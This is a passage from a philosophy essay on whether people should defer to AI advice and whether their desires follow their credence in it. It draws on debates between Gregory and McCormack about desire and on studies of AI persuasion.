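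Landes and colleagues apply the dispute to AI and mostly side with the critics of deference. They think deference to a language model is especially inappropriate because the model has no concern for truth. They prefer that users judge its reasons for themselves, since a good reason is good whoever offers it. The first argument is too quick, because a thermometer has no concern for truth either, and one can rely on it if its readings vary with the temperature. The model's lack of concern does show that one can't assume a similar connection between its statements and the truth without checking.

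Their preferred alternative, evaluating an AI's reasons, also exposes people to the large number of claims that made the AI in the persuasion experiments so effective. Participants there were almost unable to spot the false ones. Ana would be safer with two or three reasons that she has time to check than with thirty-seven. She should also avoid counting those reasons twice, because the AI's verdict adds little if it rests entirely on reasons she has already examined and accepted.

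### Whether desire follows

Whether Ana's desire will move with her credence depends partly on what desires are. Alex Gregory defends the view that a desire is a belief about what one has reason to do. His main opponents think a desire is more like a perception, in which something *appears* good. Gregory objects that appearances don't respond to evidence as desires do. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after you measure them. Appearances, he writes, "remain despite deliberation and testimony".

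McCormack (2023) defends the perceptual view in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*. He thinks Gregory makes desires too responsive to evidence. People expect you to drop a belief at once when you get strong evidence against it, but they don't expect your desires to change as readily. You might still want a third coffee before noon while believing it will make you feel sick. Gregory can reply that some beliefs also resist evidence, and McCormack agrees that the difference is one of degree. But he answers that if desires were beliefs about reasons, they should be about as responsive to evidence as other beliefs about reasons, and they aren't.

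On his own account, evidence changes desires indirectly, by changing how a person pictures the thing desired. He compares this with a walk in a eucalyptus forest. Giulia sees the saplings, which have round leaves, as a different species from the tall trees with long ones. Valentina explains that the leaves of this species change shape as the tree grows, and her testimony changes how the saplings look to Giulia, who now sees them as young versions of the same tree.

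McCormack doesn't discuss AI, but if he is right, the form of the AI's advice can affect whether it changes Ana's desire. "Staying would be better" gives her nothing new to picture, so it may raise her credence without changing her desire. A description of her father's mornings at home, with the neighbour at the door and his own chair by the window, could change what she wants, even if it were misleading or contained no judgment of value. So the advice most likely to change her desire isn't necessarily the advice with the highest likelihood ratio.

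The experiments on advice don't settle whether desire follows belief about value. Landes and colleagues asked participants to move a slider to show what *should* be done, which measures a judgment. Hackenburg and colleagues measured behaviour by counting donations, but they instructed their AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, and four and a half months later they detected no effect on a new donation decision. The AI's effect on policy opinions shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up about ten months after most of the conversations.

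A gap between Ana's credence and her feelings wouldn't refute a thesis like Broome's, which concerns rational agents and measures desire by preference. She might dread the stairs at her father's house but still choose to keep him there because she has come to think that staying is better for him. Lewis would call that a cold desire. The perceptual view raises a harder question about the norm that links credence and desire. Nobody is irrational for still seeing the lines as unequal after measuring them and finding them equal. If desires are appearances too, it isn't obvious that Ana is irrational when her desires don't follow the AI's advice. A defender of the norm can apply it only to the preferences Ana acts on.
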